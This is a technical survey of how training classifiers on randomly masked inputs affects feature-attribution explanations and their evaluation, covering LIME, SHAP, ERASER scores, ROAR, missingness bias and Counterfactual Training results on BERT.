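# Training neural networks to predict from masked inputs, and what this does for explanations

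## How inputs are masked and how explanations are scored

Masked training means training a neural network, or fine-tuning an already trained one, on inputs with some parts hidden, usually at random. The network learns to predict from what remains. Many standard methods for explaining a prediction also hide part of the input, run the network again, and record how the output changes. An ordinary network has not been trained on such inputs, so they are out-of-distribution and its outputs on them can be arbitrary. Masked training might fix this. Whether it also gives better explanations is a harder question, which requires defining some terms first.

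The networks are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, such as a film review, a photograph or a row of a patient's records, and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative". The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and people loosely call that probability the model's confidence. We write it as f(x). For a masked version of x, f is the probability of the class predicted for the original x, even if another class now has a higher probability.

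A feature is one unit of the input that someone can hide, such as a word, an image patch or a table column. The person explaining the model picks the unit, and it need not match what the model computes with. For example, a text classifier may work on embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) while its explanation uses only the presence or absence of words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) insisted on this separation in *Why Should I Trust You?*. A mask is a list with one entry per feature, 1 to keep the feature and 0 to hide it. An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a score for its importance to one prediction.

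In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that three choices define each of 26 published explanation methods: how to remove features, which model behaviour to examine (such as the probability of a class or the error over a whole dataset), and how to summarise the results as scores or a short list of features. Masked training directly affects how a model responds when features are removed.

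### Ways to mask an input

Removing a feature is awkward because most models need a value for every feature. A model built for twenty table columns can't take nineteen numbers, so the removed value has to be replaced with another.

The simplest filler is a constant. For images this is often zero, which means black in raw pixel values, or a neutral grey or the dataset's average pixel. Constants are quick and repeatable, but real objects can also be black. Blurring avoids the hard edges of a blacked-out patch but leaves some information behind. Covert and colleagues point out that a blur does little to hide something as large and smooth as a mountain. Blurring also doesn't meet their definition of true removal, which requires the same output for any two inputs that agree on the kept features.

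Text offers more options. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five:

- Put a MASK token, a special placeholder symbol, where the word was.
- Delete the word and close the gap, which shortens the text.
- Replace the word's embedding with a vector of zeros.
- Leave the word in place but block attention to it. Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the standard architecture for language, combines information across positions. With the word's attention-mask value set to 0, no other position draws on it.
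- Use a second, generative model to fill the gap with plausible words, and combine the predictions over many fillings.

The last option has a general form that covers tables and images too. Write S for the set of kept features. Conditional sampling draws the hidden values from those that go with the kept ones, and averages:

F(S) = E[ f(X) | X agrees with x on S ]

Marginal sampling draws the hidden values from the whole dataset, ignoring the values that were kept. If the height of a six-year-old is hidden, it may well fill in 185 centimetres. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional sampling is consistent with the ordinary axioms of probability, but it requires a good model of the data, which takes substantial resources to build. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute in which one side objects that conditional sampling credits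 a feature merely for correlating with features the model uses, and the other objects that marginal sampling runs the model on impossible inputs.

Covert and colleagues also list two approaches that change the model instead of the values filled in for missing features. Some methods train a separate model for every subset of features, which is impractical for more than a handful of features. Another method, INVASE, relies on a model trained on inputs with missing features, an early form of masked training.

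### From model outputs to attributions

Gradients give the quickest attribution and require no masking. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i changes by a tiny amount, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. Since a word's embedding has hundreds of coordinates, Hase and colleagues sum the gradient over them to get one number per word. Because the gradient is a local measure, it can miss much of a feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out.

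Leave-one-out, called occlusion in the image literature, masks one feature at a time and scores it by how much the model's confidence falls. It needs one extra run of the model per feature. It works poorly when features are redundant. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if a review contains "superb" or "masterpiece", and 0.10 if it contains neither. If a review contains both words, masking either one leaves the probability at 0.95, so both words score zero even though the classifier's output depends only on them.

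LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, masks many features at once, using random masks, and runs the network on each masked copy. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how local the explanation is. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which features were present, with at most K non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the attribution. A single explanation can use thousands of masked copies (Ribeiro and colleagues give a timing for 5,000), so the result depends heavily on how the network behaves on inputs with many features missing.

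SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature masked, reveal the features one by one in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it appears. Then average over all possible orders. With d features and F(S) for the model's output when only the set S is present, the score of feature i is

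φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ F(S with i added) − F(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that lack i. In the toy classifier, whichever of the two words comes first lifts the output from 0.10 to 0.95 and the other adds nothing, so each receives half of 0.85, or 0.425. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this rule meets three conditions: the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and its starting value, absent features get nothing, and a feature whose contribution never shrinks from one model to another never loses score. The theorem takes F as given, and F is where the choice of masking hides. The exact sum also needs 2^d masked inputs, about a million for twenty features. Kernel SHAP approximates it with a weighted regression like LIME's, using the weight (d − 1) / [ C(d,k) k (d − k) ] for a mask that keeps k features,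 where C(d,k) is the number of such masks. Individual masks count most when they keep almost everything or almost nothing, and an input with almost nothing left is about as far from ordinary training data as masking can go.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, such as a black image, to the input x:

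IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ evaluated at b + α(x − b) dα

In practice, a few dozen to a few hundred steps along the line are enough. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b), which is the full 0.993 for the flattened curve above. The baseline serves as the fully masked input, and choosing it matters as much as choosing a mask. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Counterexamples contradict the original paper's claim that only this method satisfies its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, have since given four sets of axioms that each single out the method within a class of attribution methods, though the user must still choose the baseline.

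### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and related scores

Such methods often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers want a way to grade them. The most common pair of grades for text comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label. Let R be the set of features that an explanation selects. Then

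sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(R removed)

For example, a classifier might call a review that ends "superb and deeply moving" positive with confidence 0.95, and the explanation might select "superb" and "moving". With only those two words kept, confidence is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. With only those two words removed, confidence drops to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The low sufficiency score is good because the two words are nearly enough to support the prediction, and the high comprehensiveness score is good because the rest of the review is not enough without them.

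The name "sufficiency" can be confusing, because a low score means that the words suffice. Both scores run from −1 to 1. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with only the selected words than with the full text, and comprehensiveness is negative when it is more confident with those words removed. Some work reverses the sign, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), which also bounds the result between 0 and 1, so that higher sufficiency is better. Scores from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

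Detecting redundancy requires both scores. For the toy classifier, an explanation that selects only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because that word alone keeps the output at 0.95. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst value possible for this classifier, because "masterpiece" keeps the output at 0.95 when "superb" is removed.

An attribution ranks features without selecting any, so the evaluator has to choose a cut, the share of top-ranked features that counts as the explanation. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average over the cuts. Hase and colleagues start at 5 per cent. The scores are still used on large language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) applies them to LIME and Kernel SHAP on five models, with cuts from 10 to 50 per cent. A score means little without its cuts and its masking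 operation, and a random ranking is a useful baseline. On the film reviews in ERASER, LIME has a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random scores.

For images the usual grades are the deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels from the most important downwards and plots the class probability against the fraction removed:

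deletion = ∫₀¹ f(top fraction t removed) dt

A good ranking makes the curve plunge, so a small area is better. Insertion starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels in the same order:

insertion = ∫₀¹ f(only top fraction t kept) dt

For insertion, a larger area is better. The deletion and insertion areas are closely related to the text scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the masking operation is the same and the cuts are fine and evenly spaced, average comprehensiveness equals f(x) minus the deletion area, and average sufficiency equals f(x) minus the insertion area.

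For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues replace pixels with a constant grey, but for insertion they add pixels to a blurred copy of the image. They observed that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may be classified as a balloon, whereas a blurred canvas has no sharp edges to cause this error. They also report that the blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of every method they tried, even though the explanations were unchanged.

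Sufficient subsets make the same idea pass or fail. A set of features is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when the rest are masked. In the review example, "superb" and "moving" form a sufficient subset, since the model still predicts "positive" at 0.90. Anchors, a later relative of LIME, uses a probabilistic version of this definition. It searches for a set of features such that, when the others vary at random, the prediction stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small tolerance δ. The whole input is always sufficient, so small subsets are the ones of interest, and there may be several. The toy classifier has two that consist of a single word.

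### Faithful, plausible, concise

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. Their classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, and LIME's explanation of one prediction featured "Posting" and "Host", words from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The words have nothing to do with religious argument, but the explanation revealed a fault in the classifier that was not apparent from its accuracy. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about photographs. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a grader who compares the explanation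 with a box drawn around the car will mark a faithful explanation wrong.

The gap also appears in measurements. On the ERASER film reviews, ranking words by the model's attention weights agrees better with the human markings than LIME does (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement), but LIME has higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* reports that even the words people mark do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

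Conciseness is a separate criterion that measures how few features an explanation needs to meet a stated standard of sufficiency. People like short explanations, and LIME enforces shortness by capping them at K words, but some models can't be explained faithfully in a few words. Suppose a classifier starts at 0.50 and adds 0.045 for each mildly approving word, so that a review with ten such words gets 0.95. An explanation that gives only "pleasant" as the reason is short but badly misleading, because that word alone brings the output to 0.545, a sufficiency of 0.405, and removing it lowers the output by only 0.045. The faithful explanation lists all ten words. A shorter one could be faithful only if the model were changed to rely on fewer words, and it would then explain a different model.

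None of these scores measures faithfulness directly. DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure it an open question and offer their scores as a starting point. When Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers from language models, sufficiency and comprehensiveness often shifted considerably while accuracy stayed stable. The scores alone cannot show whether the explanations became less faithful, or whether the altered models may simply respond differently to text with words missing.

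Masked training could help explanations in three separate ways, each of which needs its own evidence. It could make them measurable, so that a fall in confidence reflects the information lost rather than how unusual the masked input is. It could improve their scores, through lower sufficiency, higher comprehensiveness or smaller sufficient subsets. Or it could make them more accurate, so that the features an explanation selects are closer to the ones the model uses when given the whole input.

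## Why a model's answer on a masked input can mislead

Suppose an image classifier gives "flatworm" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph, but only 0.20 after someone covers a quarter of it with black squares. The probability may have fallen because the missing quarter held most of the evidence, or because the squares made the picture unlike anything in the network's training data. LIME, SHAP, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all depend on the first explanation being at least roughly right.

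### Lost information or a strange input

A model's accuracy can fall on masked inputs because the mask removes useful information or because the model wasn't trained on such inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compared these effects using ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network for classifying images. Trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the network classified 76.68 per cent of test images correctly. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5 per cent. New networks of the same design, trained on images masked in the same way, reached 63.53 per cent, so the remaining pixels still held much of the useful information. Only about 13 points of the 76-point fall remained after retraining, which means that most of the fall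 occurred because the original network hadn't been trained on masked images.

Their remedy, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), builds the retraining into a test of attributions:

1. Train a network on ordinary images and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
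4. Compare that accuracy with the result of removing the same share of pixels at random.

Removing the pixels that a good attribution ranks highest should lower a retrained model's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. On three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a gradient variant called guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, and often did worse, although all three had looked effective without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin. Both compute attributions for several noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these attributions, and VarGrad takes their variance.

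### What ROAR costs

The first drawback of retraining is that it takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) timed the evaluation of one attribution method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. It took 3,903 seconds with retraining and 18 seconds without.

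Redundant words can also make a faithful attribution fail the test. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it," an attribution may correctly pick out "great", but once that word is masked, a retrained classifier can learn to use "liked" instead, and accuracy barely changes. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top tenth of the words, retrains the model, computes a new attribution from the retrained model, masks another tenth, and so on. If the attribution method is faithful, "liked" should rank highest in the second round.

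On a set of long hospital records, which tend to repeat the same fact many times, gradients did better than random removal only under the recursive version. Madsen and colleagues also found that no attribution method was best in every case. They used a scale on which 0 means no better than random and 100 means that performance immediately drops to its lowest level. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7 with RoBERTa, a transformer, and −13.9 with an older recurrent network.

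The mask can also leak the label to a retrained network. Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR blanks it out, and the retrained network learns to answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the attribution a poor score even though it is correct. To measure this effect on real images, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

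They separate the leak from the quantity of interest with an identity from information theory. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image, and let I stand for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixels, which is what ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third can cancel the second, but it is zero if the network can infer the mask from the image, which is nearly always possible when the filler is a constant colour.

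To make the mask harder to detect, Rong and colleagues fill in each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With a constant filler, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first had produced almost unrelated rankings of attribution methods (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filler, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much, so they dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias".

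Masking can leak the label in text too, because evaluators usually compute attributions for the true label, as Madsen and colleagues point out. If "bad" counts as important only in negative reviews, masking removes it from those reviews but leaves it in the positive ones, so its presence now indicates a positive review. Accuracy can then rise as more words are masked. They argue that this can make an attribution look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. Masks drawn at random, without reference to the label, avoid this leak.

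Masking tests can overrate an attribution map for another reason. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network works. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The shape of the removed regions seems to affect how much accuracy a retrained network loses. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network was 70.99 per cent accurate when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28.15 per cent accurate when half was removed as one random rectangle. Neither mask was made using a model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects while the weaker methods removed scattered pixels, so part of the two methods' advantage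 may be that their masks are clumped.

The most serious cost, I think, is one that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge themselves: the retrained network is not the network that anyone wanted to explain. Their own test on artificial data illustrates the problem better than they seem to have intended. Each example has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

and the label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of a are non-zero, so only four features contain any trace of z, but the noise η enters all sixteen. As a deliberately terrible attribution, they ranked the twelve features without z first. Without retraining, masking those twelve quickly ruined a linear model's accuracy, which made the terrible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until all twelve were gone. Hooker and colleagues take this as support for retraining.

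But a linear model fitted to such data will normally put weight on those twelve features, because they help it estimate η and subtract it from the other four. The original model used them, but the retrained model learned to do without them. ROAR therefore correctly identified the features the task requires but misidentified the ones the original model relied on. Madsen and colleagues accept the same limit for their version, which they describe as measuring faithfulness for an architecture, not for any particular trained model.

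### Missingness bias

Masking an image adds a pattern that can affect a network's prediction, as well as removing information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50. Its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including crossword puzzle, maze and carton. With random patches missing, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle because it was responding to the grid of black squares.

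Missingness bias is a systematic shift in a model's predictions that comes from the act of masking and not from the loss of information. By the time a quarter of the image was masked, most of the changed predictions had little connection with the original object, measured by distance in WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning. Predictions changed quickly even when the patches least likely to matter were removed first. Filling the holes with the average colour or with random colours gave much the same result. Blurring them reduced the bias but left some information in place, since people could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over.

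Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects LIME. They ran it with eight filler colours, keeping the network and photograph the same, and compared the patches it ranked highest. For the ResNet, two colours produced lists that agreed little more than random lists do.

Their second check was a removal test. They masked the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed, using four rankings:

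- LIME's ranking for the ResNet itself
- LIME's ranking for a second ResNet trained from a different random seed
- LIME's ranking for a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches
- a random ranking

All four changed the ResNet's predictions at about the same rate. The test also masks patches, so it has the same bias, and this result doesn't establish that LIME's explanations were worthless. A good ranking and a random one might both have scored badly because almost any set of black squares was enough to flip the prediction.

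When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches missing at random, its own LIME ranking came out ahead of the other three. This is good evidence that masked training makes explanations measurable, because the test could now tell a real explanation from a random one, which it couldn't do before. It is weaker evidence that the explanations became more faithful, because retraining had changed both the network and how masked inputs affected it. The vision transformer needed no retraining because it can drop masked patches from its input.

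Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the usual formula for the size of the bias. Let p(c) be the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of masked inputs that it assigns to c, where each feature has the same independent chance of being masked. The bias is the KL divergence of q from p,

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(c) log [ q(c) / p(c) ]

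with the sum running over all classes. It is zero when masking leaves the class shares unchanged. If a model labels half of its ordinary scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90 per cent of the masked ones "healthy", the bias is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

Their main example is close to this one. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to detect brain tumours in MRI scans. It correctly predicted "tumour" for one scan, and did so again when shown only some of the relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour in plain view, the prediction changed to "healthy". Across many scans the errors leaned the same way, even when the masking avoided the central patches where a tumour was most likely to be. (The masked patches here were black squares that the transformer still processed, so its architecture gave it less protection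 than dropping them would have.)

A model's response to the mask itself is worse for an attribution method than random error. If blacking out an irrelevant patch lowers the probability of "tumour", LIME or leave-one-out will tend to score that patch as evidence of a tumour. A doctor reading the explanation might think the model relied on healthy tissue, when the score mostly reflected the effect of the black square on the model.

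The formula has two weaknesses. It compares only class totals, so the bias would be zero if masking changed the prediction from "tumour" to "healthy" on fifty scans and from "healthy" to "tumour" on fifty others. It also counts real losses of information as bias. Suppose 60 per cent of scans show a tumour and every patch is masked. The best guess is then "tumour" every time, but a classifier that guessed this way would get a bias of log(1/0.6), about 0.51, if it had labelled the unmasked scans perfectly. The single scan is in some ways more convincing than the score, because anyone can see that the tumour is still there.

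### What people take an explanation to mean

Hase and colleagues agree that explanations should not rely on strange inputs, but they find Hooker and colleagues' reason for this incomplete. If a trained model with fixed weights becomes less confident after some features are masked, replacing those features caused the drop. The output might have been different if the training data had included such inputs, but so would the model. They think anyone who objects to masking a fixed model needs an argument about that model.

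Theirs runs as follows:

1. People expect a feature-importance explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. What it learned should come from the training data.
2. The explanation depends on the model's outputs for masked inputs. If the training data contained no such inputs, the data did little to settle those outputs. Other things had more influence, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the model prior, meaning the tendencies that a model has before it sees the data.
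3. The explanation therefore conveys partly a different kind of information from the kind people expect.

Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. The same reasoning covers sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Their example is deliberately extreme. Someone fine-tunes BERT, a widely used language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, they replace the word with the MASK token. Since each input is one word long, every masked input is now the same, a lone MASK, and the importance of any word is

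f(word) − f(MASK)

The dictionary contains no entry for MASK, so the training data doesn't determine the model's output on it. Two training runs can therefore produce models that agree on every word in the dictionary but have very different explanations. Suppose both models give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives MASK a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. The importance of "superb", which is its probability minus that of MASK, is then 0.08 in the first model and 0.78 in the second.

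I don't think the point about fixed models also undermines this argument. In each of the two runs, replacing "superb" with MASK did cause the fall in confidence, which is consistent with the argument. The mistake is to infer from that fall that the model learned to treat "superb" as strong evidence. Similarly, in the flatworm example, the black squares did cause the ResNet to predict a crossword puzzle, and that result would be useful to an engineer who wanted to know how the network would perform with a damaged camera sensor. But we learn little from it about how the network recognises flatworms in undamaged photographs.

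The point about fixed models still limits the argument, which shows only that people may misread the explanation. A clear label ("this is how the output changes when we insert MASK") would remove some of the misunderstanding without changing the model. The first premise is also a claim about what people expect, and Hase and colleagues support it with the standard description of these explanations rather than a survey of users. They accept that different groups will read the explanations differently.

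How arbitrary a model's response to a mask is depends on its training. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict the words hidden by MASK tokens, so their response to one is hardly arbitrary, even if they never saw a masked input with a sentiment label. A ResNet trained only on complete photographs has no such preparation for black squares. Explanations may also vary with the random seed for a legitimate reason, since two training runs may produce models that rely on different words in ordinary text, and faithful explanations of those models should differ. The variation is a problem when models that treat ordinary inputs alike get different explanations because they react differently to the mask.

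Hase and colleagues propose including masked inputs in training, so that labelled data shape the model's response to them. They do not claim that this removes every influence of the seed or the prior. Like ROAR, this produces a different model, but this one can be deployed, so people can explain the same model that makes the decisions.

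## Training classifiers on randomly masked inputs

The training data in the sentiment-dictionary example contained no masked inputs, and two training runs gave a lone MASK token probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20 of being positive. Masked training adds such inputs. Suppose 60 per cent of the dictionary's words are positive, and the training set also includes a copy of each entry with the word replaced by MASK and the label unchanged. The lone MASK is then labelled "positive" 60 per cent of the time, so an output of 0.60 gives the lowest average loss on that input. Both runs should end up close to that value. If both still give "superb" 0.98, the word's importance is about 0.38 in both.

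### The recipe and its ideal solution

An ordinary training loop needs only small changes:

1. Draw a batch of labelled examples.
2. For some or all of them, choose at random which features to hide, without looking at the features' values or at the label.
3. Hide those features with the same masking operation that the explanations will use later.
4. Keep the true label.
5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label, and update the weights as usual.

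A masked input keeps its label even when the mask has removed every clue to it. For example, a positive review reduced to "the", "film" and "a" still counts as positive. No network can learn to classify every such input correctly, but it can learn how often each label is correct. In the dictionary example, a network that outputs q for MASK has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.98 at q = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of 0.67 at q = 0.6.

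The same reasoning works for any set of visible features. Write x_S for the values of the features in the kept set S, and q(y | x_S) for the probability that the network gives to class y when it sees only those. Among all examples with the same visible values, class y occurs with frequency p(y | x_S), so the average loss on them is

−Σ p(y | x_S) log q(y | x_S) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

with the sum running over classes. H(p) is the entropy of the labels given the visible features, which no choice of weights can alter. D(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The ideal solution is therefore the conditional probability p(y | x_S), the true chance of each class given what is still visible.

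In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that if masks keep each feature with probability one half, a flexible enough network that minimizes the training loss also minimizes the loss for every mask. With D features, all 2^D masks are equally likely, and the training loss is an average over them. Because the mask symbol is a value that no real feature takes, the network can distinguish the masks and minimize the loss for each one separately, which also minimizes the average.

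The proof requires masks that don't depend on the example. Otherwise the mask is itself evidence about the label, and the ideal solution becomes p(y | x_S, S). Jethani and colleagues demonstrate this with L2X, a method that trains one network to select features and another to predict the label from the selection. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel per image, because the selecting network identified the digit and encoded it in its choice of pixel. EVAL-X, a separate network trained on random masks, reached 11.4 per cent from the same pixels, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

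The ideal solution matches conditional sampling applied to a perfect classifier:

p(y | x_S) = E[ p(y | X) | X agrees with x on S ]

So masked training can reach by ordinary classification what would otherwise take a second, generative model of the data.

But the formula describes the data, not the network. Suppose a network ignores "masterpiece" in complete reviews because other words nearly always make the sentiment clear. Training on masked copies will still teach it to predict a positive review from "masterpiece" alone. Someone who then masks everything else will see strong support from a word that has no effect on the network's predictions for complete reviews. Training with cross-entropy on true labels doesn't require the network to use a word the same way in masked and complete reviews.

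A model can also sometimes infer a masked word from the words around it. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written rationales, gives the example of English negation, which attaches to an auxiliary verb. In "the critics did ___ enjoy it", the grammar suggests that the missing word is "not". Pilot experiments for *RORA* showed that models can exploit such clues. A classifier that reached the ideal solution would make this inference, so leave-one-out may give "not" a low score even when the sentence's meaning depends on it.

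One network also has to approximate a huge number of conditional probabilities at once. Jethani and colleagues tested how much this matters on three artificial datasets with 11 features, which have only 2,048 possible subsets. They trained a separate network for each subset, then graded the features that four methods selected, once with this collection and once with the single EVAL-X network. They graded by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EVAL-X gave slightly lower grades throughout, by 0.027 at most, and ranked the four methods in the same order except on one dataset, where the bottom two swapped places. These results are reassuring for small tables, but nobody can run the same check on a 100-word text, which has about 10^30 subsets.

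### How much to mask

In theory, any scheme that gives every mask some chance of appearing has the same ideal solution. In practice, the scheme determines which masks the network is trained on. If a scheme keeps each word of a 100-word text with probability one half, nearly every mask keeps around 50 words. The chance of keeping five or fewer is about 6 × 10^−23, so no training run would ever include such a mask, even though a short explanation may well select five words.

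Drawing the masking rate at random solves this. If the rate is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each word is then hidden with that probability, every number of visible words from 0 to 100 is equally likely. About 6 per cent of masks (6 in 101) now keep five words or fewer.

Mismatched masks were studied before they came up in work on explanation. Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues (2020), in *Masking schemes for universal marginalisers*, studied networks that estimate any variable in a dataset from an arbitrary subset of the others, and asked how well they do when the pattern of missing values at prediction time differs from the one in training. *Hide&Seek* (2026) reports a possible example on synthetic data, where a predictor trained with a fixed masking rate of one half did worse than a rival that learned its masks, probably because the predictor then had to work from very few features.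 This reason is plausible but untested. Even at a rate of one half, 3.3 per cent of masks keep two or fewer features when there are 11, as in the data of Jethani and colleagues.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses masked training to estimate how much each feature would reduce a classifier's uncertainty. It draws a masking rate uniformly at random for each example. To ensure that the classifier also trains on fully hidden and fully visible inputs, it hides every feature with probability 0.05 and shows every feature with probability 0.15. Training may run for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) as for a classifier that always sees every feature. To decide when to stop, it averages the validation loss over masking rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.

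### Counterfactual Training

EVAL-X is a separate network used only to grade explanations. Hase and colleagues objected that its scores may not reflect what the original classifier does, and in 2021 they applied masked training to the classifier itself. They called this Counterfactual Training because a masked input is a counterfactual version of the original. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which uses gradient descent to find altered inputs that the model would assign to a different class, then trains on them.

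Hase and colleagues double every batch by including each text twice, once in full and once with only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens (words or pieces of words) left unmasked. Both copies have the same label, and the percentages are the same ones their sufficiency score uses. They choose the tokens at random because generating a real explanation for every training example would take far too much computation.

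They compared ten ordinary BERT models with ten trained on masked inputs on each of six datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in SST-2 it is to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The other four datasets require a judgement about a longer document. The scores below, multiplied by 100, come from random search, which tries random sets of tokens, using up to 1,000 runs of the model, and keeps the set that scores best.

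| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → masked-trained | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.84 → 85.08 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.36 → 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 74.16 → 73.76 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.78 → 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 58.81 → 57.35 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.81 → 26.48 |
| FEVER | 89.66 → 89.72 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.47 → 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 68.96 → 67.76 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.29 → 22.19 |
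| SST-2 | 92.89 → 92.43 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.11 → 48.98 |

With masked training, accuracy on complete inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. On five of the six datasets, the change was smaller than the margin of error that Hase and colleagues give for either accuracy figure.

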